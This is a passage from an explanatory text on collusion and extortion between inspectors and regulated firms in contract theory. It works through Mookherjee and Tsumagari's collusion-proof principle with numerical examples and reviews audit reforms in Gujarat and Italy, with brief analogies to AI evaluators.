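| Inspector's choice | Firm reports "low" | Firm reports "high" | Firm tosses a coin |
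|---|---|---|---|
| Report "low" | 5 | −15 | −5 |
| Report "high" | −15 | 5 | −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the firm tells the truth, the inspector reports "low" and earns 5. The firm would gain nothing by threatening to report "high", because the inspector would know about the threat and could report "high" too. So the firm commits to choosing its report by coin toss unless the inspector pays. Either report would then cost the inspector 5 on average, so an inspector who doesn't pay does best to leave and earn nothing. The firm can therefore demand the whole salary of 5 in return for telling the truth.

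Every report that reaches the regulator may still be accurate. But the money the regulator meant for the inspector goes to the firm, so the inspector has nothing to gain from doing the job.

The firm loses nothing directly by tossing a coin to choose which signal to report, since its payment doesn't depend on the report. It may still lose by carrying out the threat, because the regulator might cancel the purchase if the inspector leaves. The threat therefore works only if the firm can commit to carrying it out.

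A smaller fine would weaken the threat. With a fine of 4, the coin toss leaves the inspector with 3 on average, so the firm can demand only 2. Each time the fine rises by 2, the firm can demand another 1, until at a fine of 10 it can demand everything.

The regulator cannot solve the problem by abolishing the fine. The firm's payment depends on the inspector's report of the signal, and the inspector's payment depends on the firm's report. Without a fine, each could give whichever report earned the other the most. Even if they did not, the inspector might still be more exposed to threats than under the original contract.

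### The message that protects the inspector

This extra exposure arises because an option in a contract can be useful even if nobody ever takes it. Suppose an old contract uses the payments in the table but also lets the inspector report "no finding" and collect 3, whatever the firm says. The firm, which we assume has all the bargaining power, threatens to toss a coin, as before, but an inspector who refuses is now guaranteed 3. The firm can therefore demand only 2 of the 5. The inspector agrees, reports the true signal and never uses the "no finding" option.

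The regulator could try to remove the side payment by writing its effects into a new contract, which would pay the inspector 3 for a matching report and give the other 2 directly to the firm. If the new contract listed only the reports the pair had actually sent, it would leave out "no finding". The inspector's guaranteed minimum would then fall to zero, and the firm could use the same threat to take the remaining 3.

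Mookherjee and Tsumagari fix the contract by giving the inspector an extra message that is unrelated to the signal and always brings the same minimum payment, which is 3 in the example. The inspector already earns 3 by reporting honestly and so has no reason to send it. But a threatened inspector can refuse the side contract, send the message and lose nothing. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent might be a right to declare a test incomplete and still receive its fee.

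In general, the guaranteed payment equals w under the old contract. The regulator cannot set it arbitrarily high, because a high enough payment would give the inspector and the firm a reason to send the message together and split the money.

The regulator also has to decide what happens to the firm when the inspector sends this message. Mookherjee and Tsumagari point out that if the regulator bought nothing because nobody had reported a usable signal, the inspector could threaten to cancel the firm's sale and still collect the guaranteed payment.

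The new contract therefore bases the firm's terms on the old one. Under the old contract, the inspector has a safest strategy, which guarantees w, and the firm has a best reply to it. After the protective message, the firm gets the quantity and payment that this reply would have brought. It gets the same terms if the inspector leaves, so the inspector cannot threaten the firm by leaving either.

The next table continues the example for a firm that earns 8 when both parties report honestly. Suppose that under the old contract, the lowest payoff the inspector could leave this firm with was 6, by reporting "no finding".

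| Contract | Lowest payoff a threat can impose on the inspector | Lowest payoff a threat can impose on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract | 3 | 6 |
| Reports of the signal only, with a fine | 0 | 0 |
| Protective message added, firm sells nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Protective message added, firm's old terms restored | 3 | 6 |

In the two middle rows, the firm's payoff can fall to zero because the inspector can cancel the firm's sale. In the last row, each party is as safe from threats as it was under the old contract. The firm needs no protective message because the regulator never fines it for a mismatch, and the firm can always protect itself by reporting its true cost.

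### Why the collusion-proof principle holds again

This message lets Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove the collusion-proof principle for extortionary collusion at any bargaining weight from 0 to 1. The principle is that if the regulator can achieve an outcome with some contract, it can also achieve it with one under which both parties take part, report honestly and have no reason to want a side contract.

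The proof starts with an arbitrary old contract and the outcome the pair reach under it, which may involve bribes and threats. For each signal, this outcome must be the best solution to the mediator's problem, because otherwise the mediator would have proposed a different one.

The regulator then writes a new contract. When the two reports of the signal match, the regulator buys the same quantity as before and pays each party directly, so that each ends up with what it had under the old contract after any side payment. The new contract also includes the fine for a mismatch, the protective message and the firm's adjusted terms.

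Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new contract if nobody colludes. The firm reports its true cost because the old side contract already made that worthwhile. The firm has no reason to lie about the signal, and the fine deters the inspector from lying. The inspector doesn't gain from sending the protective message, since the old outcome already paid the inspector at least w on average after every signal.

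The remaining step is to show that the mediator cannot improve on honest reporting with a new side contract. The proof shows that if it could, the pair could have done equally well with a corresponding side contract under the old rules.

The new contract gives the firm and the inspector no new way to get money from the regulator by coordinating their reports. Mismatched reports bring a large fine, so they are not worth sending. Each matching pair of reports leads to a quantity and a total payment that the two could also have obtained under the old contract. The protective message gives the inspector w and gives the firm terms taken from the old contract. In the old situation those terms come from, the inspector was following the safest strategy and so earned at least w. The total payment for the same quantity was therefore at least as high then as it is now.

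The threats are no stronger either. The inspector's guaranteed minimum is w under both contracts. The inspector can threaten the firm with any report, or with a lottery between reports. Suppose the firm in the illustration earns 8 after a "low" report and 12 after a "high" one. If the inspector threatens to choose by coin toss, the firm's expected earnings are 10.

The inspector could have made an equally strong threat under the old contract. The firm accepted 8 when the signal was "low" and 12 when it was "high", so the inspector must have had one threat that would have left the firm with at most 8 and another that would have left it with at most 12. The inspector could have tossed a coin to choose between these threats, holding the firm to at most 10 on average. The firm would have had to reply without knowing how the coin had landed, so it could not have done better than that.

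The mediator could therefore have used the corresponding side contract under the old rules, satisfied all five constraints, and reached a higher weighted payoff than the pair did. This contradicts the starting point that the old outcome was the best available to them. So no side contract can improve on honest reporting under the new contract.

The principle reduces the number of contracts the regulator has to consider. With one good to buy, two possible signals and an inspector who has more bargaining weight than the firm, Mookherjee and Tsumagari can describe a contract without lotteries by eight numbers. Six are the firm's price and lump-sum payment after each of the two signals and after the protective message. The other two are a lump sum and a delivery bonus, which fix the total payment to the firm and inspector.

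In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the regulator can prevent both bribery and extortion and do at least as well as if it had allowed them. Threats still limit what it can achieve, and whether the inspector is worth hiring depends on the bargaining weight. Khalil and colleagues, by contrast, found that a regulator may do best to allow bribery when the firm's hidden information is about its effort and the firm and inspector can forge evidence only together.

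### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that the regulator will pay the guaranteed amount to an inspector who sends the protective message, even though the message contains no information about the firm. It also assumes that the regulator can impose a fine large enough to make mismatched reports unprofitable for the pair.

The colluders also need strong commitment power. In the first table, a firm that could commit only to a particular lie could not extort anything, because the inspector could match the lie. The firm has to convince the inspector that it will choose at random. Mookherjee and Tsumagari allow lotteries in every report and threat, and use the minimax theorem to calculate w. Under the theorem, the inspector can guarantee the same average payoff whether the inspector chooses a strategy first or replies to the firm's most damaging threat. The theorem applies here because the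 inspector cares only about average earnings.

One of the less important assumptions in the main model is that every signal can occur at every cost. If a "low" signal could never occur when the cost was above 0.8, a firm that reported a cost of 0.9 would contradict an inspector who reported "low". Punishing such contradictions would create another opportunity for extortion, but Mookherjee and Tsumagari say a further adjustment to the contract can deal with it.

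Mookherjee and colleagues also consider the case where the inspector and the firm can collude only after each has separately agreed to take part. They think this fits an auditor who first meets the firm after being assigned to it. An inspector who has already agreed to take part can no longer threaten to leave. In the one-good example where the inspector has more bargaining weight, the regulator then doesn't need the protective message. The principle also extends to this kind of collusion.

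The most important assumption is that the firm sees the inspector's signal. If it doesn't, the regulator cannot ask it to confirm the inspector's report. This also creates a problem for the step in the proof that protects the firm from new threats. That step requires the firm to earn at least as much after each signal as it could have earned by refusing the side contract when that signal occurred, but a firm that can't see the signal must decide based on its average earnings across signals.

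For example, suppose the two signals are equally likely and a firm would earn 2 after "low" and 10 after "high". It would earn 6 on average, so it accepts a side contract if refusing would also bring 6. If the regulator writes these earnings into a new contract, the inspector can threaten to report "low" whatever the signal is. The firm would then earn only 2 by refusing, which may be worse than anything the inspector could have threatened under the old contract. Mookherjee and Tsumagari suggest that a more complicated set of extra messages might solve this, but they leave the question open.

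## Working out whether the inspector is worth hiring

When either side can use binding threats, an inspector is worth hiring only if the inspector has more bargaining power than the firm, and sometimes not even then. Mookherjee and Tsumagari use α for the bargaining weight that the side contract gives to the firm's payoff. They prove that when α is 1/2 or more, the regulator can do no better with the inspector than by dealing with the firm alone (Proposition 2). They also prove a condition under which the inspector is valuable when α is below 1/2 (Proposition 3).

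In one of Mookherjee and Tsumagari's examples, the regulator wants a single good, and the firm's cost c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance of a "high" signal is 2c² for costs up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − c)² for costs above it. A firm with a cost of 0.2 therefore gets a "high" signal 8% of the time, and one with a cost of 0.8 gets it 92% of the time. They give no payoffs for this example, so the figures below are new calculations based on their formulas, with the good worth V = 1 to the regulator.

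Without an inspector, the regulator posts a price of 0.50 and earns 0.250 on average, as before. If the signal were public, the regulator would pay about 0.72 after "high" and 0.42 after "low", and earn about 0.281. An honest inspector who works for free would therefore add 0.031.

### When the firm has at least as much power

Suppose the firm has all the bargaining power, and the regulator tries to use the two prices above. The firm always wants the inspector to report "high". To satisfy the usual condition for deterring bribes, the regulator could pay the inspector 0.30 for a "low" report when the firm delivers, so that the firm and inspector together receive 0.72 whichever signal they report. But the firm can use threats to take the 0.30 from the inspector, so it ends up with 0.72 for every delivery. The regulator then pays 0.72 to every firm with a cost below 0.72 and earns only about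 0.20, less than it would earn without an inspector.

The general proof shows that no other contract can do better than having no inspector. Let J be what the pair have to share after a joint report, meaning the regulator's total payment minus the firm's production cost. The side contract maximises the average of α times the firm's payoff F plus 1 − α times the inspector's payoff I. Since F + I can be at most J,

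αF + (1 − α)I ≤ αJ + (1 − 2α)I.

When α is above 1/2, the last term falls as the inspector's payoff rises. The side contract therefore gives the inspector only w, the amount the inspector can guarantee by refusing, and gives the firm the rest. The pair then choose the joint report with the largest J to maximize the right-hand side. When α is exactly 1/2, the division doesn't affect the weighted sum, but the pair still want the largest J.

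The firm and the inspector can reach this deal. The firm pays the inspector a fixed sum and keeps everything else, so it has no reason to lie about its cost. The firm already knows the signal, so the inspector has no private information to bargain with. The firm is willing to accept because, if it refused, the inspector would use its safest strategy, which earns the inspector at least w and leaves the firm with no more than it gets from the deal.

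For each report, J depends on the firm's cost but not on the signal, so the firm and inspector have no reason to let the signal affect their report, and the inspector signs whatever suits the firm. If several reports are equally good for the pair, the regulator may get a different one after each signal, but it could pick the one it prefers for each cost. It could then offer the firm the same quantities for the same total payments, without an inspector, and do at least as well.

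The result holds beyond the example, for any number of signals, for goods that the regulator can buy in any quantity, and for contracts that use lotteries. It also holds if the firm and the inspector can collude only after each has agreed to take part. A more accurate signal doesn't help either, as long as the firm also sees it and it leaves some doubt about the firm's cost.

### When the inspector has more power

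If α is below 1/2, the side contract favours the inspector, who wants to take money from the firm. This is harder than taking money from the inspector, because the inspector doesn't know the firm's cost and may demand too much from a high-cost firm or too little from a low-cost one. So the pair no longer always choose the report that gives them the most to share, and the regulator may be able to exploit this.

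The regulator can now also set the inspector's guaranteed minimum at zero. If a side contract gave the inspector less than w, the pair could switch to the fixed-sum deal described above. The inspector would then get w, the total would be at least as large, and the firm would gain too. The regulator still has to decide what the firm gets after the protective message, since a powerful inspector can use that message to threaten the firm.

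To show that an inspector can be valuable, Mookherjee and Tsumagari start with the price of 0.50 that the regulator would pay without one. They slightly raise the price after a "high" report, say to 0.52, and leave the price after a "low" report at 0.50. The regulator can then buy from some firms with costs just above 0.50 that it would otherwise miss.

The inspector has to pay the extra 0.02, because if the regulator added it to the pair's total payment, they would always report "high". After a "high" signal, a firm offered 0.52 delivers about 19% of the time, so the inspector pays 0.0037 on average. The regulator covers this with a lump sum of the same amount, which it pays whether or not the firm delivers. The table shows the payments when the inspector has all the bargaining power (α = 0).

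| Report | Firm, if it delivers | Inspector, if the firm delivers | Firm, if it does not | Inspector, if the firm does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.5200 | −0.0163 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| "Low" | 0.5037 | 0 | 0.0037 | 0 |

The firm and inspector together receive a lump sum of 0.0037, plus 0.50 for a delivery, whichever signal they report. After a "low" report, the lump sum goes to the firm to protect it from extortion. Without this protection, an inspector who has seen a "high" signal could save 0.0037 on average by threatening to report "low", which would reduce the firm's price to 0.50. With it, a firm that refused to give in would also receive the lump sum, so the inspector would have to let the firm keep that much more and would save nothing. The regulator offers the same terms if the inspector sends the protective message or leaves.

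The higher price raises the chance of a delivery after a "high" signal from 16.7% to 18.7%. Half of all signals are "high" and each extra delivery is worth 0.50 to the regulator, so the higher price adds about 0.0052 to the regulator's payoff. Subtracting the lump sum leaves a gain of about 0.0014 before rounding, which brings the payoff to about 0.2514.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that this method works only for small price rises. If the regulator raised the price too far, the lump sum after a "low" report would become so attractive that the inspector could threaten to report "high" instead. The inspector might also prefer to make a side payment to the firm in return for giving up the high price. Their proof sets two conditions that rule out these problems, and a price of 0.52 meets both.

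The contract also needs an inspector who can afford to pay the regulator about 0.016 when a firm delivers after a "high" report.

### What the signal has to reveal

An inspector with all the bargaining power isn't always worth hiring. Proposition 3 requires the signal to distinguish well between firms at the margin, whose costs are close to the price the regulator would pay without an inspector, and firms with lower costs. Let h be the chance that a marginal firm produces a "high" signal, A the average chance among firms with lower costs, and k the overall chance of a "high" signal. The inspector is valuable for every α below 1/2 if

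h > A/k.

The condition compares the benefit of a higher price after "high" with its cost. The higher price brings in marginal firms, so the benefit is larger when those firms often produce a "high" signal. But the regulator has to pay a larger lump sum, which grows with the number of cheaper firms that produce a "high" signal and would have sold at the old price anyway.

In the current example, h is 1/2, A is 1/6 and k is 1/2. The marginal firm is three times as likely to produce a "high" signal as the average cheaper firm. It only has to be more than twice as likely, so the inspector is valuable.

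The earlier example, in which the chance of a "high" signal equals the firm's cost, just fails this condition. There h is 1/2, A is 1/4 and k is 1/2, so the two sides are equal. That doesn't prove the inspector is worthless, because the regulator could also change the other payments. But in a 2022 working paper version, Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe the best contract that doesn't use lotteries, and their formulas give a payoff of exactly 0.25 in this example, the same as without an inspector. An honest inspector would add 0.017, but one who can use binding threats adds nothing, however bargaining power is divided.

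### How the value changes with bargaining power

The inspector's value doesn't jump when α crosses 1/2. The working paper shows that wherever the inspector is valuable, the regulator's payoff falls steadily as α rises, and reaches the payoff without an inspector at 1/2. (The introduction to the published article says the opposite, that the inspector's value falls as the inspector's own power grows, but the working paper's proof contradicts this.)

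The next table shows this for the example with the sharper signal. The regulator keeps the price after "low" and the pair's delivery bonus at 0.50 and chooses the best price after "high", rounded here to two decimal places. Each price above 0.50 meets the conditions in the proof.

| Firm's bargaining weight α | Price after "high" | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.2527 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.2520 |
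| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.2511 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.50 | 0.2500 |

As α rises, moving money from the firm to the inspector matters less in the side contract. The loss from leaving a unit of money with the firm, measured in units of the inspector's payoff, is (1 − 2α)/(1 − α). This is 1 when the inspector has all the power, 1/3 when α is 0.40, and 0 when α is 1/2. As the loss approaches 0, the pair hardly care who gets the money, so they collude almost as well as they would if the inspector knew the firm's cost. The regulator then has to pay a larger lump sum for any given price rise.

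The regulator can do slightly better than the first row by also lowering the bonus and the price after "low". When α is 0, the working paper's formulas give a payoff of about 0.2534, with a bonus and "low" price of about 0.47 and a "high" price of about 0.55. Lotteries might improve on this, but Mookherjee and Tsumagari found the best contract with lotteries too hard to work out.

Even an inspector with all the bargaining power therefore adds only about 0.0034 in this example, roughly a ninth of what an honest inspector would add. Inspections are also free in the model. If each one cost more than 0.0034, the regulator should not hire the inspector.

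Mookherjee and Tsumagari treat bargaining power as fixed and known to the regulator, but suggest it depends partly on who appoints the inspector. A firm that can choose among many inspectors has more power over the one it picks. They argue this helps explain why reforms in India and Italy that stopped those being audited from choosing their own auditors had such good results.

### Why weak collusion does less damage

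Under weak collusion, the inspector in this example is always worth hiring, whatever the bargaining power. The regulator can pay the firm the same prices as before, 0.52 after "high" and 0.50 after "low", while reducing the pair's delivery bonus to about 0.494 and paying the inspector a lump sum of about 0.0048. After either signal, the inspector's average loss on deliveries equals the lump sum. The regulator earns about 0.2533, exactly what it would earn at those prices with an honest inspector.

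This works because the inspector cannot commit to reporting "low" if the firm refuses a side contract, so the regulator doesn't have to pay the firm to make that threat harmless. Under extortionary collusion, lowering the bonus also costs the regulator more. The regulator then has to offer the firm a lower price after the protective message, or the firm and inspector would gain by sending the message together. But a lower price makes the message a stronger threat against the firm, so the lump sum has to rise again. The working paper shows that the regulator always earns strictly less under extortionary collusion than under weak collusion in this kind of one-good model.

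According to Mookherjee and colleagues, bargaining power doesn't matter under weak collusion, even though the inspector doesn't know the firm's cost. The test is whether some side contract would make either the inspector or the firm better off without hurting the other, and that doesn't depend on whose payoff counts for more.

The inspector's sympathy for the firm does matter. Mookherjee and colleagues consider an inspector who values both personal income and the firm's profit, and find that more sympathy never helps a regulator that contracts with both parties. An inspector who values the two equally is worthless, even under weak collusion, because sympathy makes the inspector less eager to extract money from the firm and so removes the friction that the regulator relies on. Mookherjee and colleagues take this as an argument for hiring outsiders with no personal ties to the firm.

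Under weak collusion, the inspector may also add nothing if the regulator can buy only one unit. In the example, a regulator that valued the good at 2 or more would do best to pay 1 and buy from every firm, so there would be no lost sales for an inspector to recover. If the good is divisible, the regulator can use the inspector's report to adjust how much it buys at each cost. Mookherjee and colleagues show that the inspector is then valuable under weak collusion whenever the regulator values the first small amounts highly enough to buy something from every firm.

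### Why hard evidence can survive a powerful firm

Khalil and colleagues find that an inspector can be worth hiring even if the firm has all the bargaining power, as long as the inspector is likely enough to find evidence. This seems to contradict Proposition 2, but they make different assumptions about what the inspector knows and can report.

In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the firm cannot change its cost, and the firm and inspector can together report any signal they like, so a powerful firm can get the same report whatever the inspector saw. In Khalil and colleagues' model, the inspector may find proof of what the firm did, and neither of them can forge that proof alone. A firm deciding whether to take care therefore has to consider what the inspector will find.

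Under the earlier contract that prevented both bribery and extortion, a firm gained 3 from taking care. This gain didn't depend on how the firm and the inspector would have divided a bribe, so it is still 3 even if the firm has all the bargaining power.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari note that in both models extortion hurts the regulator more when the firm has more bargaining power. But if the inspector has all the bargaining power, extortion does the regulator no harm in Khalil and colleagues' model, while in the one-good example it still removes most of the inspector's value.

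### Why the regulator should not leave everything to the inspector

A regulator that wants the inspector to have more power could use full delegation, signing a contract only with the inspector, who then hires the firm. This gives the inspector all the bargaining power, but the firm no longer has a contract with the regulator to fall back on.

Mookherjee and colleagues show that under weak collusion, paying the inspector and leaving the inspector to pay the firm is strictly worse than having no inspector if the inspector and firm can also collude on whether to take part. In the current example, suppose the regulator pays the inspector 0.50 for each delivery. The inspector does best by offering the firm about 0.38 after a "high" signal and 0.24 after a "low" one, and keeping the difference. Many firms that would have sold at 0.50 now refuse. The regulator's payoff falls to about 0.133, compared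 with 0.250 if it paid the firm 0.50 directly, and changing the payment to the inspector hardly helps.

The regulator loses under delegation because it pays two information rents. The firm keeps some profit because the inspector doesn't know its cost, and the inspector keeps a margin on top. Allowing threats doesn't help, because the firm already gets nothing if it refuses the inspector's offer and the inspector can't threaten it with anything worse. Mookherjee and Tsumagari conclude that delegation also doesn't benefit the regulator under extortionary collusion.

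This result depends on when the inspector must commit to taking part. If the inspector and the firm can collude on participation, the inspector can wait to learn the firm's cost before accepting the regulator's contract, and will reject any contract that would lose money. The regulator therefore cannot recover the inspector's margin by charging a fee in advance.

If the inspector has to accept the contract before colluding with the firm, the regulator can sell the inspector something like a franchise, in which the inspector pays a fixed fee and receives a large payment for each delivery. The inspector loses money if the firm turns out to be too expensive, but has a strong reason to secure a delivery. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort found that delegation could be the best arrangement in some of these cases. Mookherjee and Tsumagari find that extortion makes delegation best in more of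 them, because extortion reduces what the regulator can earn by contracting with both parties but doesn't affect what it can earn by delegating.

Mookherjee and colleagues also describe a limited form of delegation that avoids the problem under weak collusion, even if the inspector and the firm can collude on whether to take part. The inspector normally deals with the regulator on behalf of both, but the firm has the right to bypass the inspector and ask the regulator to take a separate report from each of them. The firm never needs to use this right, but having it gives the firm a better alternative to a low offer from the inspector, and the regulator can then do as well as with any other contract. Mookherjee and colleagues compare it to a worker's right to appeal to senior management against their direct manager's evaluation.

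## Deciding who appoints, assigns and pays the inspector

A regulator can shift bargaining power towards the inspector by making the appointment itself instead of leaving it to the firm. Mookherjee and Tsumagari compare a firm that picks its own inspector to the only employer in a town, which can turn to another candidate if one objects to its terms. When the regulator assigns the inspector, the firm and the inspector can deal only with each other, so they divide any gains more equally.

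Suppose a false clean report is worth 10 to a firm, and an inspector would want at least 1 for the risk of writing it. If ten inspectors compete for the work, they undercut each other until one agrees to lie for little more than 1. An assigned inspector with equal bargaining power would get 1 plus half of the remaining 9, or 5.5 in total. Assignment makes the lie about five times as expensive, but the firm still gains 4.5 by buying it.

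Assignment may therefore not be enough, because in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model an inspector whose bargaining weight only equals the firm's is still worthless to the regulator. But their model leaves out another effect of assignment. The inspector's next job no longer depends on a favourable report, so the firm can't promise more work or threaten to withhold it. The reforms in India and Italy provide evidence on the effects of taking the choice of inspector away from the firm.

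### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm can keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

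Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that they found to be eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and placed 233 under a new one, which had four parts:

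- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: a common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Backchecks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
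- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The backchecks also showed how much the plants actually emitted. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system too. They didn't tell the auditors there in advance, and the results didn't affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

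Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, but backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also closed about 70% of the gap between reported and actual pollution levels. Some auditors continued to lie. Of the reported particle readings, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

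The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the increase in readings within the legal limit. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because an honest report was most likely to bring them severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

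The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping them, because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

### How much assignment achieved by itself

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment contributed to these effects. Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, followed by pay for accuracy a year later. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the parts, and say their sample was too small to test each one on its own group of plants. Mookherjee and Tsumagari mention only the assignment of auditors when they describe the experiment, which makes it look like a more direct test of bargaining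 power than it was.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The scheme therefore did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

Some evidence suggests that the other parts of the package also mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues could not randomise the timing of this change, but they found no similar jump at the other plants. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a backcheck at a plant they had audited.

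Duflo and colleagues expect each part of the reform to work poorly alone. Randomly assigned auditors would still invent readings if they earned too little to cover the cost of sampling. If plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for lenient ones even under central payment, and auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. Higher pay without backchecks would let an auditor pocket the extra money or share it with the plant. To isolate the effect of random assignment, researchers would need a group of plants with randomly assigned auditors, ordinary fees and no backchecks.

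Central payment has a similar weakness. Paying auditors a flat fee from a pool, as pooled funding for AI evaluators would, stops the firm from openly paying more for a more favorable report. But as with Tirole's production engineer, flat pay gives the auditor no reason to refuse a secret payment. If secret payments continued, a regulator could expect to see the pattern that backchecks found in Gujarat, where too many readings fell just below the limit and independent measurements disagreed with them.

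Backchecks fail if the checkers also begin to collude, which Duflo and colleagues think could happen in the longer run. The audits and backchecks would then agree but both be wrong. The final survey in Gujarat might not have revealed this, because the backcheck agencies also took most of its samples. To detect such collusion, the regulator would need occasional readings from a laboratory outside the scheme.

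Firms can also avoid being audited. In each year of the experiment, roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit, even though they could be closed for it. Some were not eligible or had shut down, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits. A regulator should therefore investigate missing reports as well as suspicious ones.

### Municipal auditors in Italy

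Italy's reform comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone, because it left the auditors' duties and the rules on their pay unchanged. Every Italian municipality must have an independent accountant, or a board of three in larger places, to audit its budget. Before the reform, the municipal council, in which the mayor controlled a majority, appointed the auditors. They served for three years and could serve a second term.

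In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a random draw from a public list. Local offices of the interior ministry now draw three names for each position, and the municipality must appoint the first candidate who is eligible and willing. The draws began in December 2012, but each municipality switched only when its auditor's term ended, which for some was as late as 2015. The dates depended on old appointment cycles that mayors could not change.

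Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, uses these dates to compare municipalities that had already switched with those still waiting. Her data cover 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. The draw removed most of the old ties between auditors and politicians, as the table shows.

| Share of auditors who | Chosen by the municipality | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the municipality they audit | 31% | Under 1% |
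| Serve a second term | 57% | 1% |
| Share a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

After a municipality switched, its net surplus rose by about 16 euros per resident, or 8%. This measure leaves out transfers from other levels of government and interest on old debt, which the current mayor does not control. Debt repayments rose by 8% to 9%. Municipalities achieved this without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20% because they taxed more property, not because they raised rates.

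The reform had larger effects where the auditor was more likely to have been under local influence. This held for all three of Vannutelli's measures of that risk: local corruption investigations, the municipality's previous appointment of a resident as auditor, and the poor state of its finances.

She also finds suggestive evidence that the prospect of reappointment had given mayors power over auditors. The reform had a larger effect where the last auditor under the old system was in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than where the auditor was in a second term. The improvements came from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

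Even so, the reform changed more than bargaining power. About 60% of the auditors on the new list had never audited a municipality before, and in small municipalities most of the improvement came from these newcomers. Larger municipalities could receive only auditors with municipal experience, and their finances also improved, so new people cannot be the whole explanation. Auditors also advise municipalities on tax collection, so some of the extra revenue may have come from better advice. Vannutelli measures budgets and has no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks to show whether the audit reports became more truthful.

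Random assignment can fail when the auditor is independent but knows too little. According to a later abstract of Vannutelli's paper, the effects of random assignment increase with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a trade-off between bias and information. If a regulator had given up too much expertise for independence, backchecks would find mistakes both for and against the firm, whereas a corrupt auditor's mistakes would mostly favour the firm.

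The other danger is that politicians will bring back the old system. In December 2019, large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit boards. A regulator could detect a return to the old system by tracking the figures in the table, since second terms and local appointments would become common again before budgets deteriorated.

### Splitting the inspection between people who cannot coordinate

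A regulator can also reduce each inspector's power by dividing the inspection among several people. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study self-interested regulators who, like the inspectors here, can collude with a firm. They show that dividing tasks among these regulators can make it easier to write a collusion-proof contract.

For example, suppose a plant has a faulty boiler. Hiding the fault saves the plant 10 if its waste records are in order, but only 4 if a waste violation has already come to light, because the plant then faces restrictions anyway. Suppose also that a bribe is worth as much to the inspector as it costs the plant. A single inspector who checks both the boiler and the waste knows when the plant would pay 10, so in that case the regulator has to offer a reward of 10 for reporting the fault.

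Now suppose one inspector checks the boiler and another checks the waste, and neither knows what the other has found. The boiler inspector can ask for a bribe of at most 4 if the plant is to accept it whatever the waste inspector found. A reward of 4 is then enough to keep the boiler inspector honest, and the regulator saves 6 whenever the waste records are in order.

The saving depends on the boiler inspector asking for a bribe small enough that the plant is sure to accept. The inspector could instead demand 10 and, if the plant refuses, still report the fault and collect the reward of 4. Laffont and Martimort therefore limit their result to "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its characteristics. In the example, the saving also depends on who proposes the bribe. A plant with clean waste records knows that the fault would cost it 10, so it can offer the inspector 5, which is more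 than the reward. Splitting the work therefore gives less protection against a firm that is strong enough to set the terms of the bribe.

The two inspectors could also share what they know, which would leave the regulator no better off than with a single inspector. In all of these failures, the boiler inspector would report faults at plants with known waste violations, where no bribe can exceed 4, and hide them at plants with clean waste records. Backchecks would then find most of the hidden boiler faults at the plants with the cleanest records.

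### Relying on the inspector's reputation

Some inspectors depend on public trust for their income. If buyers stop believing a laboratory's certificates, producers stop paying for them. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when the threat of losing this income keeps a certifier honest without any reward from a regulator.

In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one good to sell. Its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers will pay exactly what they believe the quality to be. They discover the true quality only after using the good. A certifier can find out the quality at a cost of c and announce it for a fee of p. Buyers trust the certifier until they discover a false certificate, after which they never trust it again.

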